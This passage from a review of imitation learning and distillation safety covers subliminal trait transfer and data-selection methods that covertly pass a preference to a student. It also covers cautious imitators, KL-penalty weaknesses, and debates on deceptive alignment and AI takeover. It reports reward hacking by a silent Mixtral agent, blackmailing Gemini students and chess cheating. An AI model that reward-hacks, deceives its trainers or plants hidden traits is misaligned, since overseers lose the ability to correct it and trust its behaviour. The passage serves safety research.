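More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 different sequences, the preference transferred strongly at every rank and under full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't necessary for transfer. Forty passes over 10,000 sequences were much less effective at high ranks than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues argue that a student with few examples and many trainable weights can memorise the numbers, but that with more examples or tighter constraints, it is simpler to learn the preference that produced them.

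The choice of optimiser caused a similar disagreement. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer in language models needs an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Feng and colleagues obtained transfer with plain gradient descent from 100,000 different examples, but not from 10,000 examples repeated for the same number of steps. Tang and colleagues also obtained it with plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

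This evidence rules out the claim that subliminal learning only happens with LoRA. It doesn't settle the argument about context, because Feng and colleagues used the model's default system prompt in both training and testing. Their percentages come from whichever learning rate produced the strongest trait while the student still wrote coherently, so an ordinary training run might produce less transfer.

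### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed its traits to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. Traits could also pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both descend from the same checkpoint. The abstract of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". Dubiński and colleagues also found that letter counting did not transfer from Qwen to NVIDIA's Nemotron.

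Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students on number sequences. They counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
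| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining, so only the first row meets the theorem's condition that both models start fine-tuning from the same point. Traits also transfer in the other rows, but the effect is usually small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come from long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

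The gap between same-model and different-model pairs largely disappeared with on-policy distillation. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But this signal was less hidden, because the teacher's next-token probabilities still included "bear" even though the text never mentioned bears. When Tang and colleagues limited the comparison to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from a small Pythia to a larger one.

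Traits also pass between models in phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues described in 2026. The teacher favors something, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing number sequences. A keyword filter and a language model that knows the target then remove any answer that seems to hint at it. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference from the remaining answers.

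These data are more closely related to the trait than they look. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, which reports early experiments of this kind, the Reagan teacher answered "Policy advisor" when asked to describe an ideal job, and suggested "Optimizing energy production nationwide" when asked how an AI could help. Neither answer mentions Reagan, but thousands of answers with a political slant could well add up. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. Phantom transfer is therefore weak evidence that hidden, meaningless signals pass between unrelated models. A better explanation is that the filter left faint clues that any model can recognize.

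This also fits the Gemini experiments, where habits passed between models with different starting weights through ordinary answers.

### Selecting data instead of writing it

A developer can transmit a preference without having the teacher write anything. Logit-linear selection, introduced by Aden-Ali and colleagues, starts from an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The teacher gives each pair a score:

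w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the teacher's probability, p the prompt and s a system prompt such as "You really love owls." The score w is high if the system prompt makes the teacher favour r⁺ over r⁻ more than it otherwise would. For example, if s raises the log-probability of r⁺ by 2 and that of r⁻ by 0.5, then w is 1.5. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student to favour the preferred responses.

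The usual training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has a setting β that is raised to strengthen the KL penalty for moving away from the original model. On two datasets, Feng and colleagues found that a stronger penalty increased the transfer of traits, although one might expect it to protect the student. On one of these datasets, students barely acquired the preference for owls at β = 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made the preference stronger.

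### What filtering and small updates can prevent

Filtering still removes explicit examples, and a careful reader may catch the faint clues behind phantom transfer. But when the teacher and student share a base model, the remaining signal may have no meaning a reader could recognise. Changing how the teacher samples its text can help. Zur and colleagues reduced transfer by restricting unlikely tokens, but the preference for owls still transferred in about 28% of cases.

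Choosing a teacher from a different base model is a stronger precaution against this kind of signal, but a student usually copies a teacher more closely when both share a base model. Developers who merge specialists often start the student and its teachers from the same checkpoint. Subliminal learning is strongest in that setup, so these developers have a particular reason to test each specialist for unwanted traits before distilling it. The *Nature* abstract similarly advises evaluators to examine where models and training data came from, as well as how a model behaves.

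One training run is not enough to show that a dataset is safe, because another run with a different adapter or a larger sample could give a different result. The same number sequences left a fully fine-tuned student almost unchanged but gave a student trained with a rank-1 adapter a strong preference for cats.

Keeping the student's weights close to their starting point does not reliably prevent transfer. The preference grew stronger both with a low rank, which limits the directions in which weights can move, and with a weight penalty, which limits how far they move. If a preference corresponds to a simple change in the model, as the steering-vector experiments suggest, a tight constraint can allow that change while blocking more complicated ways to fit the data.

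Complex traits may behave differently. In Feng and colleagues' version of the MNIST experiment, transfer peaked at ranks between 8 and 64, perhaps because lower ranks could not represent the task. They also cite work in which a KL penalty towards the original model stopped misaligned behaviour from spreading beyond the domain of the training data. The same kind of constraint can therefore suppress one unwanted trait and strengthen another, and researchers cannot yet predict which it will do.

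## Guarantees from asking the teacher, and the weakness of a KL penalty

A student trained by any of the methods described so far has to produce an output, even when its training leaves the right one unclear. A student that detected such cases could ask its teacher instead of guessing.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks in this way and proved limits on how far it can depart from its demonstrator, which can be a person or, in distillation, the teacher model. Their setting is harder than in most earlier theory. DAgger learns from repeated episodes, such as a driving program that can restart after each crash, while this imitator has one continuous run with no restarts. They also do not assume a limit on how bad an event can be, whereas Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes a maximum reward.

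### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each has a prior weight, which is the probability that this model is the right one before any evidence comes in. Each step then works as follows:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by weight and keep the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
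3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator, who chooses the action instead.

Suppose a shop wants a program to handle refund requests as its clerk would, and two models of the clerk remain, with equal weight.

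| | Approve | Decline | Ask the clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If model A is right, the clerk approves 90% of the requests that the imitator passes on. Customers therefore get a refund with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87, and a refusal with probability 0.13. The clerk alone would refuse 10%, so refusals are 1 + θ = 1.3 times as common as they should be.

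The clerk's answers also change the weights. One approval moves them from 0.5 each to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With α = 0.01, the imitator drops model B when its weight falls below 1%, which takes roughly 20 questions, or about 70 requests. After that, only model A remains and the imitator stops asking the clerk.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agency, where an employee describes suitable restaurants for three fussy clients. Each description has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants a "yes" for each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the employee an average of 487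 times, and no client quit. About 12,300 of the steps in a run involved a request and so required a choice, and the imitator asked the employee in about 4% of them.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator and |A| the number of available actions. The bounds all use the quantity

C = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then the expected sum of its cubes over an endless run is limited:

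E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ C

The probability of asking must therefore shrink, but it need not reach zero. For example, the theorem allows a probability of 1/√t at step t, which would mean about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

A second theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true demonstrator always stays in the plausible set. The guarantees about behaviour depend on this, so α must be much smaller than w.

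The main theorem covers any event in the first t steps. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Let P be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge and the true demonstrator still in the plausible set. If P is larger than p, then

P · (ln(P/p))³ ≤ t² · C

Rearranging this gives the published theorem's explicit, slightly looser bound on P. The true demonstrator may also drop out, so the event's total probability is at most P + α/w.

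An event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator must therefore be unlikely under the imitator too. But the limit falls very slowly as p shrinks. In the refund example, where C is 120 million, the theorem guarantees that an event's P stays below 1% over 1,000 requests only if the clerk's own probability is below about 10^(−99,000). The limit on the expected number of questions is just as loose. It isn't useful until after 120 million requests, although about 20 questions are usually enough. Cohen and colleagues regard the dependence on α and w as a weakness and think better bounds may exist.

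One step in the proof gives a more practical limit. As long as the true demonstrator is in the plausible set, the imitator never chooses an action with higher probability than the demonstrator does, because it uses the lowest probability in the set for each action. Asking the demonstrator adds θ times the demonstrator's probability. Any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, which is never more than twice.

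Suppose the clerk's probability of a harmful action is at most one in a million at every step, whatever has happened before. Then the imitator's probability is at most two in a million per step, or 0.2% over 1,000 steps, plus the α/w chance that the true demonstrator drops out. With α = 0.01, that chance is 2%, so the shop would need a much smaller α, which would make the imitator ask more often.

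A claim about rare harm requires this kind of ratio limit. The limit doesn't cover a demonstrator that is safe only because it seldom gets into dangerous situations, or harm that builds up from many ordinary actions. In those cases the factors of 1 + θ can multiply from step to step, which is why the general theorem is much weaker.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the reverse KL divergence between the distributions over sequences of events under the imitator and under the demonstrator. Over t steps, this divergence grows no faster than t^(2/3), so its average per step tends to zero.

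### Whether a neural network student meets the assumptions

The list of models has to include the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. The requirement is easier to meet when the demonstrator is a teacher network with the same architecture as the student, but not when the student is much smaller. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the guarantee would still hold if the closest model on the list rarely caused the harmful event, but they haven't proved it.

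The teacher also needs a reasonable prior weight. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so with equal prior weights the teacher gets 2^(−16 billion), and α must be smaller still. No practical run would be long enough for the bounds to be useful. The developer can raise the teacher's weight by first letting it make every choice for a while. If each observed action halved the weight of the wrong models, 16 billion actions would be enough, far fewer than the trillion tokens NVIDIA's Nemotron students trained on. But in the worst case each action rules out only a few models.

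Computation is a harder problem, because the plausible set can contain up to 1/α models and the imitator has to run all of them at every step. Ordinary training produces only one set of weights. An ensemble of separately trained students is the obvious substitute, but it lacks the guarantee because its members can all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues do cite a 2019 experiment in which an imitator became more robust by deferring to the demonstrator when the members of an ensemble disagreed.

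The demonstrator must be available to answer. This is easier in distillation because a teacher model, unlike a human expert, can answer at any time. But the developer has to keep the teacher running, which offsets some of the savings from using a smaller student. Some tasks, such as braking a car, also leave no time to ask.

Finally, the setting must be fair, meaning the teacher and the rest of the world respond to an action the same way regardless of which model chose it. Suppose users notice a pause whenever a student consults its teacher, and trust those answers more. The same answer then has different effects depending on which model wrote it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

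### How many questions the imitator might need

Alignment researchers debated the result under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post announcing an early version of the paper. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the goal its developers trained it for. The worry here is a treacherous model, which predicts the demonstrator correctly until an important moment and then predicts something harmful.

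Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, offered a hard case. Suppose there are 1,000 models of the demonstrator, one of them correct, and 1,000 decisions to make. On 999 of the decisions, a single wrong model disagrees with all the others. On the remaining one, every wrong model predicts the same catastrophic action and only the correct model disagrees. The imitator can't tell these decisions apart, because one model disagrees with the rest on each of them, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

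Michael Cohen agreed that the number could be this high and noted that the proven bound was even worse. But he considered the case far-fetched because, in practice, most wrong models would fail on the first observations, so the number of questions would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano replied that competent treacherous models would make almost no early mistakes, and that a theorem relying on such mistakes would need to include them as an explicit assumption.

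Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a way to reduce the number of questions in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are two actions, each model predicts one of them with certainty, and all treacherous models together have a prior weight of at most ε. The imitator adds up the weight behind each action. It acts when one side leads by more than ε or has no opposition, and otherwise it asks. Treacherous models alone then can't swing a decision. If the true demonstrator has a prior weight of at least δ, the number of questions is on the order of

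log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion, this comes to about a thousand questions, compared with a billion for 1/δ.

Christiano accepted this for demonstrators that always act the same way in the same situation, but doubted that ε/δ would be small. If describing the demonstrator takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if some treacherous model's description were 100 bits shorter, which would make the ratio at least 2^100. Cohen expected treacherous models to need longer descriptions, because each must predict the demonstrator's actions and also determine when to betray it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, since it may generate that part while it runs. Neither could measure the ratio, which determines whether the method is practical.

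Evan Hubinger at first objected that the paper assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah pointed out that the paper treats the training process as Bayesian, that this process might still select a treacherous model, and that the algorithm does limit this danger. Hubinger accepted the correction but still objected that gradient descent finds one model that fits the data, while the guarantee comes from keeping many models and acting only when they agree. Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different random starts. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave very similarly, and probably more so as they get larger, so they might agree even when the imitator should ask the teacher.

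### Training for reward with a KL penalty

Developers often want a model to do better than the people or models it imitates. A common approach is to train a base model by imitation, continue with reinforcement learning, and charge a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π is the model in training, π₀ the base model and R(y) the reward for output y, training maximises

E[ R(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

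This is reverse KL, with the base model in the teacher's place, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must gain nothing, so R(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) has to be the same for every output. Rearranging gives the solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in full:

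π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained model therefore multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. An output with zero probability under the base model would stay at zero, though a softmax never gives exactly zero.

Suppose ordinary answers earn a reward of 0.5, and a trick that exploits a flaw in the reward function earns 1. The base model uses the trick once in a million outputs.

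| β | Increase in the odds of the trick | Probability of the trick | KL from the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 148 times | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats |
| 0.05 | 22,000 times | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.03 | 17 million times | 95% | 12.8 nats |

Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 makes the model use the trick almost always instead of occasionally. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a penalty that works for one reward can fail for another. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of output.

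Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point anyway. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) found that when a model learns from its own outputs, it tends to settle on the solutions closest in KL to the original model. Fine-tuning on fixed examples can move the model arbitrarily far away. But staying close to the base model is reassuring only if the base model is safe.

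### Why an imitator is a weak reference point

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The base model usually approximates some trusted policy, such as the behaviour of the people who wrote its training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to the base model does not keep a model close to the trusted policy. The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

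KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which is part of the problem. If A is close to B and C is close to B, A can still be infinitely far from C. Suppose the shop's clerks would never send a customer's refund to their own bank account. In an unfamiliar situation, a base model trained on their records gives this a probability of 0.5%, because nothing in the records rules it out. The forward KL from the clerks to the base model is only 0.005 nats there, so the base model appears to imitate the clerks very well. A model that then learns to steal every refund in that situation incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats, measured against the base model, but the penalty would be infinite if measured against the clerks.

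Imitation training makes the forward KL small, but safety here depends on the reverse KL between the final model and the trusted policy. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) makes the same distinction. With only an expert's recorded demonstrations, a developer can estimate KL(expert ‖ policy) but not KL(policy ‖ expert), because the records don't include the expert's probabilities for actions outside the demonstrations.

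Distillation can avoid this difficulty if the developer still has the teacher, because the teacher can score any output the student writes. The developer can then compute the penalty against the teacher itself rather than an imitation of it. But if the teacher only approximates the people its developer trusts, the same gap may exist between the teacher and those people.

The main theorem in the 2024 paper shows how small the penalty can be when something new happens. It uses an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as a possible model of the demonstrator and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. The proof has four steps:

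1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator well. Write a second version that behaves in the same way until some event E occurs for the first time, and then does whatever earns close to the maximum reward.
2. The second version needs some number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward and how to search for a good plan. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
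3. Until E occurs, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of training data can separate them.
4. When E does occur, the imitator still gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to a switch to reward-seeking. A trained model that makes the switch pays at most Δ bits of KL, once, however long it continues.

This limit does not depend on the demonstrator's behaviour, so it is the same even if the demonstrator would never act that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, since merely reaching a certain time step counts as a new event. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from even enormous datasets. A model with a fixed KL budget can also imitate the base model until such an event occurs, keeping its budget until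 then.

How worrying this is depends on Δ. If the switch took 20 bits, the bound would be 13.9 nats, about the KL divergence needed to make a one-in-a-million output certain. A program that plans for reward would be much longer. At 1,000 bits the bound is 693 nats, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a KL budget of 20 nats would fail. But a model allowed 0.01 nats per token could accumulate 693 nats in about 70,000 tokens, which is not long for an agent that works for hours.

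Other measures of closeness can be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference model stays impossible.

### A model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, using its base version as the imitator. The model in training, which they call the agent, wrote the schoolteacher's lines in a conversation with a pupil, and the base model wrote the pupil's. After each of the pupil's replies, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

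The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised it, the agent never started to learn. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

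With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to make the schoolteacher say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Silent turns are short, so many of them fit into 256 tokens, and the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, silence had become a pattern in the text and the base model predicted more of it, so continuing added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used its budget the same way but kept the conversation silent less reliably.

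GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first model in each pair.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When the researchers extended the conversations to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, the KL per token halved. But the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL instead of the average per token. In the collapsed distillation runs, too, the KL per token was tiny although the complete answers changed a lot.

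The link to the trusted policy is weaker. A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering a pupil with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations people collect for training, so they infer that the agent is further from real people than from the base model. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often such conversations appear in Mixtral's training data.

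The experiment also leaves out the theorem's central case, since no unprecedented event triggers the behaviour and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Silence was a simple strategy, but the theorem relies on reward-seeking itself being simple to describe, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. They did show that an agent can use a modest KL budget to push a language model into a simple pattern, which the model then continues with almost no further KL divergence.

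### Whether reward generalises further than behaviour

A penalty for departing from familiar behaviour may also prevent useful behaviour. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. A superhuman system would need a more direct definition of good and bad.

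Another argued that rewards have much the same problem, since someone who can generalise from earlier rewards to a new situation can probably also generalise from earlier examples of normal behaviour. The reply was that rewards generalise further, because a person can confidently reward a won chess game, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken any of the steps that led to it.

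This argument is good where success is easy to recognise and hard to fake, but less convincing when a model can earn the reward in a way nobody intended. In Dubiński and colleagues' chess task, for instance, the way to win was to cheat, so a reward for winning would have encouraged cheating. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with such rewards, which usually track what people want but stop doing so under strong optimisation. They accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system, and aim for performance that is somewhat better than human without being catastrophic.

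A different comment compared the silent schoolteacher with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. In both cases, an optimiser finds a change that is small by some measure but has a large effect. Classifiers become more robust when they examine an image at several scales, so a KL penalty might work better if it also applied to summaries of a conversation. The summary "the teacher never speaks" would look odd even if each silent turn did not. The commenter noted that the idea needs a test of whether the base model assigns such summaries low probability.

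According to a comment on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and has little effect on long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating. The Mixtral experiment gives this some support, since the agent changed the course of whole conversations after incurring a penalty early on. The penalty does apply to unusual plans, but only once per plan, when the model commits to it.

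### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the base model with the cautious imitator from 2022. They sum up the usual penalty as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" and their version as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities from its models, so an action keeps some probability if any model gives it any. The cautious imitator uses the lowest probability from any plausible model, so a single plausible model can rule the action out.

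In the refund example, suppose model A is right and a trained program declines every request. The clerk declines 10% of the time, so the correct penalty is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. An average of the two models gives declining a probability of 0.25, so its penalty is only 1.39 nats. The cautious imitator's penalty is the full 2.30. If model A gave declining a probability of zero, the correct penalty would be infinite. The cautious imitator's penalty would also be infinite, but the average's would be only 1.61 nats.

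This works for any action. While the true demonstrator is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so

KL(model ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(model ‖ demonstrator)

Any model within a given budget of the cautious imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator, but the budget must be small to rule out rare harm.

KL divergence measured from the cautious imitator is often too large. For a program that approves every refund, it should be 0.11 nats but is 0.51. When the plausible models disagree completely, the cautious imitator assigns every action zero probability, so no program can stay within any KL budget. The trained model must therefore be allowed to do nothing and ask for help.

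As with the original imitator, nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal. They think an ensemble might be a step towards an approximation, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the plausible alternatives. One commenter on LessWrong wondered what such an imitator would ask in cases like the search for a malaria cure. If no demonstrator has done anything similar, the plausible models may disagree at almost every step, and the people it asks may not know the answer either.

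## Whether a good imitator would be safe

Until someone can build a cautious imitator at the scale of a language model, a developer who wants safety from imitation has to rely on an ordinary student. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such a student would probably not cause human extinction if it imitated well enough. Their article, published in *AI Magazine*, considers very advanced systems trained only to imitate humans.

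The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction.
2. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell from a human.
3. An advanced imitator is hard to tell from a human.
4. So an advanced imitator would very likely not cause extinction.

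They say that anyone who disagrees needs a careful account of how training towards such a safe target could go wrong. They answer six attempts to give such an account. They rewrote all six in their own words, so the originals are worth checking.

### Planning inside a predictor

Two of the six come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) argues that even an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, needs goals to decide how to think, since it must choose what information to gather and which methods to try. Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. Predicting a person well may require some part of the network to direct its attention, with accurate prediction as the goal. Extra resources help with most goals, so this part might try to seize the world's resources to predict better.

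Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the network would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. It may need to know a lot about the Earth, but in training it never observes its choices changing anything there. A simpler model, in which its choices affect only the calculation that produces the prediction, explains all its experience. Yudkowsky points out that every computation has physical effects, since even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by the width of a neutron or so. Cohen and Hutter accept that hardware might leak in this way, but they see no reason for the network to look for an effect it has never observed. Their reply is convincing, partly because a plan that takes years can't improve a prediction due in a fraction of a second.

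In a 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky wrote that a system able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions lead to a goal) must contain that ability somewhere. Cohen and Hutter's version of this argument adds that the reasoning routine would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. They answer that a planning routine only produces a plan. If it were asked how to use a keyboard to get computers manufactured, it would return a list of keystrokes, and nothing would happen unless something else typed them. An imitator also needs to simulate human planning, which is often a bit lazy, rather than the best possible planning.

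This refutes the takeover story, but the tweet's narrower claim still holds. An imitator connected to an email account carries out the plans it predicts a person would make. Its safety depends on whether it has learned that person's way of planning or a more extreme one.

### Explaining the data wrongly

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worried that even a good imitator might be unsafe. A flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn roughly the process behind them, including planning, but is unlikely to learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Krueger was unsure how much this matters and noted that the mistakes might be harmless.

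Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to fit all its training data. No human has ever behaved like a planner that takes over the world just to be sure of succeeding, so a model that predicts such behaviour would fit the data badly. A model that behaves like a human in most situations and like a perfect optimiser in a few would be needlessly complicated. This reply works well for extreme planners, because their everyday decisions would also differ from a human's. For example, a clerk who planned without limit would probably not go home at five. The reply is weaker for small errors, since a student that is slightly more ruthless than its demonstrator fits the data almost as well. Google DeepMind's Gemini students, for instance, blackmailed more often than their teachers.

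In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI causes a disaster after reading an old text during training about "Clippy", an AI that turns against its makers. It assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy and estimates that Clippy would earn an enormous reward, so it starts to act as Clippy would, then treats its own actions as further evidence that it is Clippy. Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument about imitators, in which a model infers that its recent outputs belong to a story about a superintelligence and continues the story.

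They reply that "humans wrote this text" is a better explanation of the training data, because it is true. Even if a user sets up such a story, the imitator will write what a human author would, and no human author knows a plan that would really take over the world. Branwen's AI was also trained on rewards, which give it a reason to act like Clippy, so the story is not about a pure imitator. But human authors do know how to do less serious harm. The fictional AI escapes through a routine attack on a badly coded website, and a real imitator playing a villain could copy such an attack from many written examples.

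Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to simpler ones, like the idealised imitator in the work on KL penalties. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings may evolve. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that such beings might try to influence anyone who uses the predictor. They could arrange for their program to output correct predictions for a long time, then a wrong one when it matters most.

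Cohen and Hutter object that these beings would have to guess which world's data to reproduce. If they choose at random from a range of important worlds, a program could choose from the same range without simulating any beings, and should be shorter. If leaving out the beings saves 50 bits, the shorter program starts with about a million billion times the weight. Christiano has argued that the program with the beings could instead be the shorter one, because beings who want their output to be read can make it easy to locate, while a camera on Earth is hard to pick out from everything else in the universe. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different doubt, that beings inside a program could not run the ideal predictor to see how they might influence it, because no program can compute it.

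The dispute is unresolved for the ideal predictor, but it matters little for distillation. A neural network does not search through simulated universes, and Christiano thinks only that the argument might be correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raises the most serious objection. It considers trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning they search possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from the one used in training. In the paper's example, a program learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things. Its training score is the same either way, so the difference appears only when it enters a maze with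 blue doors.

A deceptively aligned model has a different objective from the one it is being trained for, and it understands that it is in training. It performs well so that training will not change it, and it expects to pursue its own objective later. This requires an objective that extends beyond the next training update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that training will end.

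Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter had to construct a version for imitators. It compares two networks that predict a person's recorded actions equally well:

- The honest network simulates what the person would do and outputs the result.
- The deceptive network contains the same simulation, plus a subagent with its own goals. In training, the subagent lets the simulation's answer through. In real use, it can replace that answer with an action that serves its goals.

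Both networks have the same prediction loss, so the loss alone cannot tell them apart.

Cohen and Hutter first question whether the subagent would have the beliefs it needs. It would have to see itself as part of a program that runs on a computer on Earth and persists from one update to the next. But a subagent exists only because it helps the network predict, and it can do that while treating each calculation as if nothing existed outside it. Nothing in training requires it to care what happens after the calculation ends, or to identify with later versions of the network.

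But some of this knowledge could be useful for prediction. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a model that understands its own situation may be better at predicting how developers selected its training data, what other AI systems will write, and its own outputs if any appear in the data. Gradient descent might then adapt this understanding for deception. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a model that could infer which articles came from outside its pretraining data even after researchers removed all explicit dates. An advanced imitator may therefore know what training is and be able to recognise when it is over. That knowledge still doesn't give it a long-term goal, so the first reply makes deception less likely but doesn't rule it out.

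### What prediction loss would do to a hidden subagent

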